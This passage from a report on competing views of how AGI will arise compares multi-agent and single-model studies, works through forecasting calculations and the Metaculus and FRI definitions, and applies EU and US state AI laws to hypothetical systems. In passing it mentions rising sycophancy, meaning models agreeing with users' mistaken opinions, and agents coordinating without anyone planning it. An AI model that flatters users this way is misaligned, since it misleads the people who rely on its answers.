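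LLMs are a bigger problem for Drexler's model. OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after his report, and its successors can translate, write code and answer medical questions, which he had expected separate systems to do. He has since acknowledged that LLMs weaken his argument that a single general system would be too complicated to build, though he doesn't think they refute it decisively. He was more accurate about how people would use AI than about how they would build it, since companies still adapt LLMs to particular jobs through further training and instructions.

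### The patchwork hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to agents built on LLMs. The paper mainly proposes safeguards for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Its patchwork AGI hypothesis adds two claims to the patchwork view, that the agents would have complementary skills and that AGI could arise without anyone intending it. AGI would then be a "state of affairs" rather than a single thing.

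The argument starts from the uneven abilities of present models, which are good at some tasks and poor at others. Agents also differ in their tools and scaffolding, the software that guides a model through a task. Scaffolding designed for one field often makes an agent worse at others, so agents become specialised even when they run on similar models.

Tomašev and colleagues say that a group of agents can do financial analysis even when none of its members can. In their example, Agent A, the orchestrator, receives a request for a financial report and has Agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines everything into a summary.

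The agents in the example differ mostly in their tools. If Agent A also had a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code, it might write the whole report alone, and many current agents have all three. A group also can't make up for a weakness that all its members share. For example, if no agent can improve at a job over several months, adding more such agents does not obviously help.

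The cost argument is stronger. Suppose processing an invoice costs $1 with a leading model and 2 cents with a small specialised model that does equally good work. A firm with 100,000 invoices a month would pay $100,000 for the leading model or $2,000 for the specialised one. Tomašev and colleagues expect many specialised models to remain in use even if leading models become much cheaper, because the specialised ones may still cost slightly less. This explains why a market of specialists would exist, but it does not show that the market would become generally intelligent before any single model did. Businesses could send routine work to specialists and keep a leading model for rare and unfamiliar problems, which most require generality.

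Agents also need a common way to communicate. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents exchange tasks. Each agent then only has to support a shared standard. Otherwise, 100 agents could need 4,950 separate connections, one for each pair. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills. If connecting agents stays difficult, the network will remain sparse and general intelligence will arrive later, if at all.

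Tomašev and colleagues think patchwork AGI could emerge gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduced an orchestrator much better at assigning tasks. It might not need an orchestrator, since agents could find and hire one another. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated during a test without anyone having planned it. The network could also include people doing narrow or physical jobs, as long as the agents set the goals, though Tomašev and colleagues call this a weaker form of patchwork AGI.

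### How anyone would know

A company can test a single model before release, but there might be no clear moment when a patchwork of agents becomes generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest several signs to watch for, some much easier to measure than others.

| Proposed sign | How measurable it is | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A group regularly solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across many kinds of task | Good on fixed tests, poor in an open network | More computing for the group than for its members |
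| The best groups complete harder and harder tasks | Good, if testers know how long the tasks take people | Better individual models |
| New combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability more often | Poor, because there is no agreed way to count kinds of ability | More thorough testing |
| Some agents form a stable core that exchanges a lot of information | Good for anyone who holds the message records | Routine business, such as payroll |
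| Problem-solving suddenly improves while the group gains resources and coordinates more closely | Fair, since it combines several measurements | The release of a new model |

The table's top row is closest to what the hypothesis claims, but Tomašev and colleagues do not specify how many kinds of task would be enough. The methods for finding tightly connected groups in message records have a different problem, because they come from studies of human social networks. Unlike people, agents copy themselves and create assistants that disappear an hour later, so it may be unclear which agents belong to a core.

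Better individual models could produce several of these signs, so testers would need to track single agents as well as groups and give both the same amount of computing power, as in the test suggested earlier.

### One agent against a group

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, running each model as a single agent and in four kinds of group. In an independent group, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In a centralised group, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In a decentralised group, the agents discussed the problem in rounds, and a hybrid group combined a lead agent with some discussion. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement.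 All the agents had the same instructions and tools, and a single agent got more rounds of work to make up for working alone.

| Task | Single agent's success (%) | Best group's success (%) | Best group's relative change | Lowest change reported for a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
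| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all groups and benchmarks was −0.3%. Small differences in the command-line and software rows could be due to chance, because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each of those benchmarks.

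The finance tasks were easy to divide. One agent could study regulation and news, another the company's official filings, and a third its operations, while the lead agent combined their findings. A single agent searched for one thing after another and covered too few topics. The total computing budget was fixed, so the benefit probably came from making the agents look at several topics and letting each concentrate on one.

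In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent made a wall from a rock called diorite by looking up the recipe and putting six pieces on the crafting grid. A centralised group had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting, which was the only necessary job of the three.

Dividing a fixed budget among several agents causes more trouble when a job has a long chain of steps. Suppose a job needs 12 steps in strict order and the total budget is 30 steps. A single agent can finish with 18 steps left. If three agents have 10 steps each, none can finish alone, so one must hand over to another and explain what has changed. The explanation uses up part of the budget and may omit something important. Kim and colleagues call this loss a "coordination tax".

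The tax rises quickly with the size of the group. They fitted this equation to the average number of turns, where n is the number of agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Three agents would take about 24 turns, six about 69 and ten about 157. Kim and colleagues infer that, with a fixed budget, a group of more than three or four leaves each agent too little to work with. Their own tests suggest a looser limit, since groups running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

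The token budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched them at about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they also report that centralised groups had less than a third as many successes per token as single agents, with almost the same success rate (46.3% against 46.6%). Both results can be right only if the groups used about three times as many tokens, perhaps because the budgets didn't count some of the messages. If so, the groups' losses look even worse, and the extra tokens may explain part of the gain in finance.

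Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This would favour the one-method view, because better models would gradually make groups unnecessary for any given job. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task on the last two benchmarks. However, the best groups outperformed a single agent that already completed 62.9% of the office tasks, and the effect behind the rule was no longer clearly statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the small number of benchmarks, which was six. Groups could also stay useful for harder tasks, because there will always be some at which a single agent usually fails.

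### Paying for more tokens

A company that uses a group of agents may not care about equal budgets if the answers are good enough. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search, saves the plan, and creates three to five subagents that search at the same time. Each subagent has its own context, so it can read a lot of material and send back only what matters. The lead agent then decides whether to continue searching, and a separate agent adds the citations.

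On Anthropic's own research test, a group with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. When both were asked to find all the board members of the technology companies in the S&P 500, the group succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

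As far as Anthropic's account shows, the single agent in this comparison was not given as many tokens as the group. Anthropic found that single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and groups about 15 times as many, so a group used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The company's engineers say that groups work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. A single agent given the same number of tokens might have closed much of the gap, though its context would have filled up sooner.

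The engineers did not recommend groups of agents for every task. They thought most programming had too few parts that could be done independently, and that agents were still poor at delegating. An early version of their system created 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

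Agents can build software in groups, but in the application-building tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), larger groups used more tokens in total, even though tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. For example, if one agent used 1,000 tokens and eight used 400 each, the number per agent would fall by 60% but the total would more than triple. Using fewer tokens per agent is therefore a poor reason to prefer a group, unless the group also finishes sooner or produces better software.

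### Groups made from copies of one model

Most groups in these experiments consisted of agents running on the same model or on two models from one family. Tomašev and colleagues allow that a patchwork could be built this way and see an advantage in it, because copies of one model may be less likely to work against each other.

If a group of copies could together do the whole range of work but no copy could do it alone, that would support the patchwork view of where general intelligence is located. It would also support the one-method view of where general intelligence comes from, because one kind of training produced every copy. Giving the copies different instructions or tools would not make them separate lines of work under this report's counting rule, because it adds no new way of learning. If each copy could do the whole job given enough time, the group would look more like one system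 running in several places, and even the patchwork interpretation would be doubtful.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) proposes a design that combines the two views. Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, regards an LLM as a necessary store of patterns that cannot control its own reasoning. He would add a layer in which several LLM agents debate a question, a judge tests their arguments, and a shared memory records their conclusions. He argues that training models to reason for longer does not provide this control. His evidence includes a rise in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, as the GPT-5 models became more capable. The rise shows that training had not solved the problem, but a different kind of training still might. If the extra layer were necessary, the way the agents were organised would be part of the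 intelligence, even if every agent ran on the same model.

The patchwork view would have better support if variety among the members made a group more capable. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web research tasks. Mixed teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. In teams that worked by discussion, mixing added 2 points, mostly because of the stronger member. Variety alone doesn't seem to help much. But these teams combined general models of different strengths, all with the same tools, whereas Tomašev and colleagues mean specialists that can each do something the others cannot.

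Researchers could test whether a group needs its specialists by building a group of real ones and replacing them, one at a time, with copies of the best general model, given the same tools and budget. If performance held up, the specialists' only benefit would have been to save money. Performance would probably drop on protein folding, which Brin says still needs a specialised model. An LLM that sends such problems to a specialised model is already a very small patchwork. The hypothesis needs many more cases like this, in enough different fields that the group is general and no single member is.

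## What each view implies for forecasts

Two people who agree about how quickly language models, robots and continual learning are improving can still give dates for AGI that are ten years apart, because they disagree about how these lines of work combine. If a general system needs several components, AGI will arrive only when the last of them is ready, but if any one route is enough, it will arrive as soon as the first one succeeds.

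### The slowest part or the fastest route

Two forecasters could agree about every component of AGI and still give different forecasts, because one thinks AGI needs all the components and the other thinks any one is enough. If three components each have an independent 60% chance of being ready by 2035 and AGI needs all three, the chance of AGI by then is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. If any one is enough, AGI fails to arrive only when none is ready, so its chance is 1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or 93.6%.

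People who hold the convergence view can easily forecast too early a date. If AGI needs three independent components, the chance of having all three is only 12.5% in the year when each reaches 50%. For a 50% chance of having all three, each has to reach about 79%, which could take many more years. If any one component is enough, each needs to reach only about 21%.

Independence is unrealistic, though, because these lines of work depend on the same chips, investors and researchers. A chip shortage would delay both chatbots and robots, and a better transformer would help both. If the three components were perfectly correlated, they would arrive together or not at all, and both answers would be 60%. The correlation is probably partial. For example, AI funding might have an even chance of holding up, with each component having a 90% chance if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Each component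 would still have a 60% chance overall.

| How the three chances are related | AGI needs all three | AGI needs any two | AGI needs any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21.6% | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| Partly dependent on the same funding | 37.8% | 59.4% | 82.8% |
| Perfectly correlated | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The convergence view corresponds to needing all three, though those figures are slightly too high because somebody still has to join the parts. The patchwork view is closer to needing any two, since a network that lacks one specialist can sometimes use another agent or a person instead. The one-method view is harder to match to a column. Someone who backs a particular method should use its 60% and ignore the others. The last column applies only if each of the three methods could succeed alone. If only one of them can ever work and nobody knows which, the chance is still 60%, however many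 companies are trying.

### When one line speeds up the others

These calculations leave out the possibility that one line of work could speed up the rest. A language model that could do AI research might help engineers build better robots even if it could never control one itself.

Suppose the slowest component needs ten more years of work at the present pace, and after three years AI makes the work five times as fast. The remaining seven years of work then take 1.4 years, and the component is ready after 4.4 years. If AI can speed up only half of the remaining work, because the other half consists of testing robots in real kitchens, the component is ready after 7.2 years.

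| Speed-up after year three | AI speeds up all the remaining work | AI speeds up half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.5 years | 8.25 years |
| 5 times | 4.4 years | 7.2 years |
| 100 times | 3.1 years | 6.5 years |

The second column hardly improves after the fivefold speed-up, because the kitchen tests take three and a half years however clever the AI is.

This possibility brings the one-method and convergence views closer together on dates. A single method might produce the automated researcher, which might then help people develop the other components. The convergence view would be right about what a general system contains, but the system could arrive soon after the date supporters of the one-method view predicted.

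### How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models and works faster as a result. It adds that no system can yet design and develop its successor without people. OpenAI says that it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

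Both companies have an interest in how investors and governments see their progress, so an outside check is valuable. METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, investigating Anthropic's research, with access to data on unreleased models. According to the Indian Express, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

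The unreleased models affected this estimate. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier figure from Anthropic was about 1.7, and that anyone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump instead of a faster trend.

METR attached substantial caveats to its estimates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and that its estimate of AI's share, about 80%, was very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look fast. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times.

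In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its employees do. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who replied that the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

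Even a doubling is well short of the fivefold speed-up in the example. Whether a speed-up grows depends on how strongly better AI feeds back into research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents this feedback as a set of loops. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. For example, AI that is 10% better might raise research output by 5%, an elasticity of 0.5. If 5% more research then makes AI another 4% better, the second elasticity is 0.8 and the product is 0.4. The next round adds 1.6%, and the total improvement levels off at about 17%. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last.

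Using existing data, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loops were not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger. This is compatible with METR's result, because a weak loop can still produce a speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI could become much better at AI research benchmarks without improving at the broader range of valuable work. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists explain that they study these loops to learn whether to expect AI capabilities to accelerate.

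The broader improvement is most doubtful for physical work. An AI researcher might suggest a better way to control a gripper within a minute, but somebody still has to test it on a robot, which can make only so many attempts in an hour. Household robots remain unreliable on unfamiliar jobs, as the results for π0.7 showed. Practice inside a world model, as in Dreamer 4, could reduce real-world testing, and AI might also speed up robot design and manufacture. METR's figures cover AI model development, so they are little help in judging how soon either would happen.

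### A forecast revised within a week

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, changed its forecast dates five days after METR published its report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

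They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. A company with this system would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Most of the group's methods give similar dates for the automated researcher. Extending either the recent rate of progress in a straight line or Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do gives the second half of 2027. Employees' estimates of their own productivity point to mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulations that match METR's result, and a later date when the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

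The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several of the dates are too early for the same reason. In the AI Futures Project's August forecast, three methods, based on coding speed, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, also gave almost the same answer. This made Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member with the shortest timelines, slightly more confident, but the group had to revise its forecasts in November. Lifland and colleagues published the new forecasts quickly and warn that they may contain errors.

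### How long a task AI can do

Supporters of the one-method view often forecast by extending a trend, which makes sense if the same method will keep producing the improvement. The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks because no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. The tasks range from few-second steps to research problems that experts can spend eight hours on.

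METR also reports a stricter horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For a preview of Claude Mythos in May 2026, this was 3 hours and 6 minutes. About nine more doublings would take it to 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. A model would reach that horizon in mid-2029 if it doubles every four months, or in late 2031 if it doubles every seven. If AGI requires a horizon of ten years of work instead of one, these dates would be about one and two years later, respectively.

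Nobody knows which threshold is right. The AI Futures Project now prefers other methods, partly because it's unclear whether any finite time horizon would be long enough for an AI to replace a company's programmers. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus objected to judging a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. He admired METR's collection of software tasks but thought METR publicized far stronger conclusions than the tasks could support.

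The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, models would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For 90% reliability on the same kind of task, the forecast was closer to hours or days. On the convergence view, even a perfect forecast of this trend would give the date of only one component of AGI, and not of others such as a robot's ability to repair a sink.

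### Forecasting questions that favour a view

A forecasting question needs rules for deciding when the event has happened, and for AGI these rules can favour one of the three views. Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from the public, has two prominent questions about general AI.

The easier question is about a "weakly general" system and does not require a robot. An older version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires the system to pass a Turing test, which means passing for a person in conversation, and a test of common sense in reading ambiguous sentences. The system must also do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play.

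The harder question, about the "first general AI system", does require robotic abilities. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the question's criteria for a betting market. The system must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, given suitable hardware and written instructions. It must also pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, average 90% on a broad test of knowledge, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems typical of job interviews.

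Both Metaculus questions require a single "unified" system and exclude any system "cobbled together" from specialised parts. A patchwork of agents could therefore pass every test and still not qualify, but a system with separately developed parts could qualify if it was integrated enough to report its own progress while building the car. Someone who holds the patchwork view should therefore forecast a later date on Metaculus than they would for AGI as they understand it.

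The questions also require a system to meet every criterion at once, so the date depends on the slowest one, as in the three-component calculation. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against the weak version because of Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" rule. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the Metaculus definition as both too strict and too loose. Robotics is lagging, so AI might do most remote work before it met the definition, but a system could also meet it and still be unable to handle long projects.

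The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys a panel of AI experts, uses a definition closer to the economic reading of AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. No robot is necessary, and a commercial product made of many specialised agents could presumably qualify. But because the system must meet the standard in every such occupation, the arrival date still depends on the occupation where that takes longest.

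AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts another milestone, the "Automated Coder", which arrives when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a system might be useless in a hospital or a law firm, but the forecasters care about it because it could speed up all the other lines of work.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | Requires physical work? | Central estimate |
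|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | October 2026 | No | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2026 | Yes | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | No | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | No | 2047, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, Automated Coder (Kokotajlo) | April 2026 | No | Mid-2028 |
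| Lifland and colleagues, Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | No | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting events, mostly in politics. The estimates of 2050 and 2047 are often quoted without their condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happened. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by a median date gives about a 40% chance by 2050. The chance would reach 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

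The middle half of the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI runs from September 2026 to November 2029, starting about a month before the date of the forecast. A past date can make sense because the question resolves to the day when developers first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges accept it much later. Many forecasters may think that the system already exists.

Metaculus also has a median forecast of 28.1 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligent AI in January 2030, ten months before the "first general AI system". Different people answered the questions, so the medians need not be consistent. But superintelligence could still come first if AI surpasses people intellectually before a robot can build the model car.

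### How much the definitions explain

The two Metaculus questions give a rough idea of how much definitions matter. They have similar numbers of forecasters, but their medians are a little over three years apart. That difference would explain only about a seventh of the roughly 23-year gap between the earliest Metaculus date and FRI's expert median. Requiring a robot can't explain the rest, because the experts left out physical work and still gave a much later date.

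A better comparison is between FRI's AGI and the white-collar automation that Lifland and colleagues forecast. The two milestones are similar, yet the AI Futures forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance of white-collar automation before 2028, while FRI's experts think AGI is more likely to arrive after 2050 than before. FRI's conditions on price and availability and the AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody slows development could each explain a few years of the gap, but together they could hardly explain two decades. The FRI survey also closed six months before METR reported on Anthropic, and some of the experts may have changed their minds since.

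People disagree a great deal even when they answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts by FRI's experts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasts can also change greatly while the definition stays the same. The Decoder reported that Metaculus's forecast date for a weakly general system moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed without a system that settled the question. The median forecast for Anthony's (2020) harder question was June 2033 when the question had been open for nearly six years, and November 2030 a year later. Definitions probably explain a few years of the spread in forecasts, and beliefs about the pace of progress explain much more.

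People who expected fast progress have recently made more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of developments and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred. Experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In spring 2026, for example, the experts on FRI's panel expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, and METR's result for Claude Mythos had nearly reached that by 8 May. But accurately forecasting the next year of software tests doesn't show that a forecaster is right about how many components AGI needs.

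A forecast with no definition is much harder to score. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the last of nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is "AGI 2027". The review grades its own predictions each year, and its policy is to grade a prediction with several conditions on all of them, but this one has none. The AAAI survey doesn't provide a date either, because it had no question about one.

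### Early signs and a gradual arrival

People who hold the one-method view should watch whether performance on messy, hard-to-check work catches up with performance on software. If larger models trained in familiar ways close the gap, the long trend lines will become much better evidence about AGI.

On the convergence view, forecasts should depend most on the component that is furthest behind. A robot that worked reliably in unfamiliar homes should change the forecast a lot, as should an agent that was much better at its job after six months of doing it, while another perfect mathematics score should hardly change it. For the patchwork view, the best early sign is still a group of AI systems that outperforms its best member when both use the same amount of computation.

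Automated research would affect all these forecasts, so the pace of work outside the AI laboratories' own benchmarks is worth tracking. If AI can speed up the other lines, robotics teams should begin finishing projects sooner. A laboratory that writes software twice as fast but takes just as long to improve a robot hand would be closer to the example in which AI speeds up only half the work.

Even with good evidence, AGI may not have an obvious arrival date. A date still means something if the forecaster specifies a threshold, but the exact threshold matters less to forecasters who expect faster progress. On a test like the one on which GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, moving the threshold from 80 to 90 would delay the arrival date by two years if models gain 5 points a year, but by only six months if they gain 20.

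Separate dates for office work, physical work and human-like learning would be more useful than one date for AGI. Kanan's forecast of the mid-2030s applies only to human-like learning. A patchwork AGI would be harder to date even with a clear threshold, because it could become general through thousands of small changes by different companies. Metaculus might be unable to backdate its arrival to the first public description of the system, because nobody may have described the network as a system.

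## What each view implies for law and oversight

Companies need to know which rules apply before they release a product, so lawmakers tie duties to something easier to check than general intelligence. The trigger can be a model, its developer, its use, or an event such as an accident. Rules triggered by single models suit the one-method view, but they may miss a system that becomes general when someone combines several models, or a network in which no single model is general.

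### What triggers the present rules

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The provider, usually the company that puts the model on the market, must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

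Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model falls into this category if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, but the provider can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as its autonomy, its access to tools and its ability to learn new tasks.

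The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or make images or video from text. A large model that only transcribes speech still falls outside the definition, because its range of tasks is too narrow. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

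California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier" models, which they define as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers of such models will operate in all three states. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a developer's duties depend on its revenue as well as the compute used to train its models. These companies have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first in the United States.

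| Rule | Main trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic model duties | Model with a wide range of abilities; 10^23 FLOP as a guide | In application since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Model with leading abilities; presumed above 10^25 FLOP | In application since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
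| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; risk plans and audits from 2028 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machine or safety component sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

The state laws also impose some duties only after a particular event. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in Illinois and New York, and within 15 days in California. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), such incidents include a death that follows loss of control of a frontier model.

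The Machinery Regulation, by contrast, covers the whole machine, however much computation went into its models. If a robot uses machine learning to stop its arm when a person comes close, and this behaviour can change as the robot learns, an outside body must assess that safety function before the robot goes on sale. The manufacturer must also make sure that a self-evolving machine stays within its defined task and movement space, which could be difficult for a household robot marketed as having no fixed list of tasks.

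### Four systems under these rules

The table below applies the EU and state triggers to four imaginary systems.

| System | EU AI Act's model duties | State frontier laws | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained with 10^27 FLOP | Basic and systemic-risk duties | Covered; the heaviest duties depend on revenue | Little, while its weights stay fixed |
| A robot that joins five models of 5 × 10^24 FLOP each | Basic duties for any of the five that is general | None, even if regulators add the five together | Whether the five count as one model |
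| A network of agents from several developers | Duties for each model that qualifies, none for the network | Duties for each developer of a model above 10^26 | Who answers for what the agents do together |
| A model under the threshold at release that keeps learning | Basic duties, and perhaps systemic-risk duties later | None until its total passes 10^26 | Which later learning counts |

A model trained with 10^27 operations is the easy case for regulation, but the revenue rule leaves a gap because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train one and still avoid the heaviest duties under state law.

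The robot's five models used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in total, two and a half times the EU threshold. But the AI Act distinguishes a model from the system built around it, and the compute presumption applies to models. If the five models only exchange messages, the natural reading is that each is counted separately and none reaches the threshold. If the builder trains them further as one network, so that corrections pass through all five, a regulator could reasonably add the totals. The legal result might therefore depend on a design choice that makes little difference to what the robot can do, and companies would have a reason to keep their models separate. The Commission could still designate one of the five, but if the robot is general only because the models are combined, each model alone may not seem capable enough. Under the state laws, the builder would need 21 models of this size to pass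 10^26 FLOP, even if regulators added them up.

Who made the parts also matters. A robot company that bought all five models would become the provider of one only if it used more than about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it.

A network of agents is harder still to regulate, because none of these laws sets a threshold for one. The Illinois Act's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that involves a frontier model and kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not "materially contribute". If a hundred agents each did a small part of something harmful, it is unclear whether any one model's contribution would be material. Damage spread over thousands of small incidents might not count.

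Suppose the model that keeps learning used 9 × 10^24 FLOP before release and its developer uses another 10^24 a month to update it. If the updates count toward the total, the model passes the EU threshold after a month and the state threshold after about seven and a half years.

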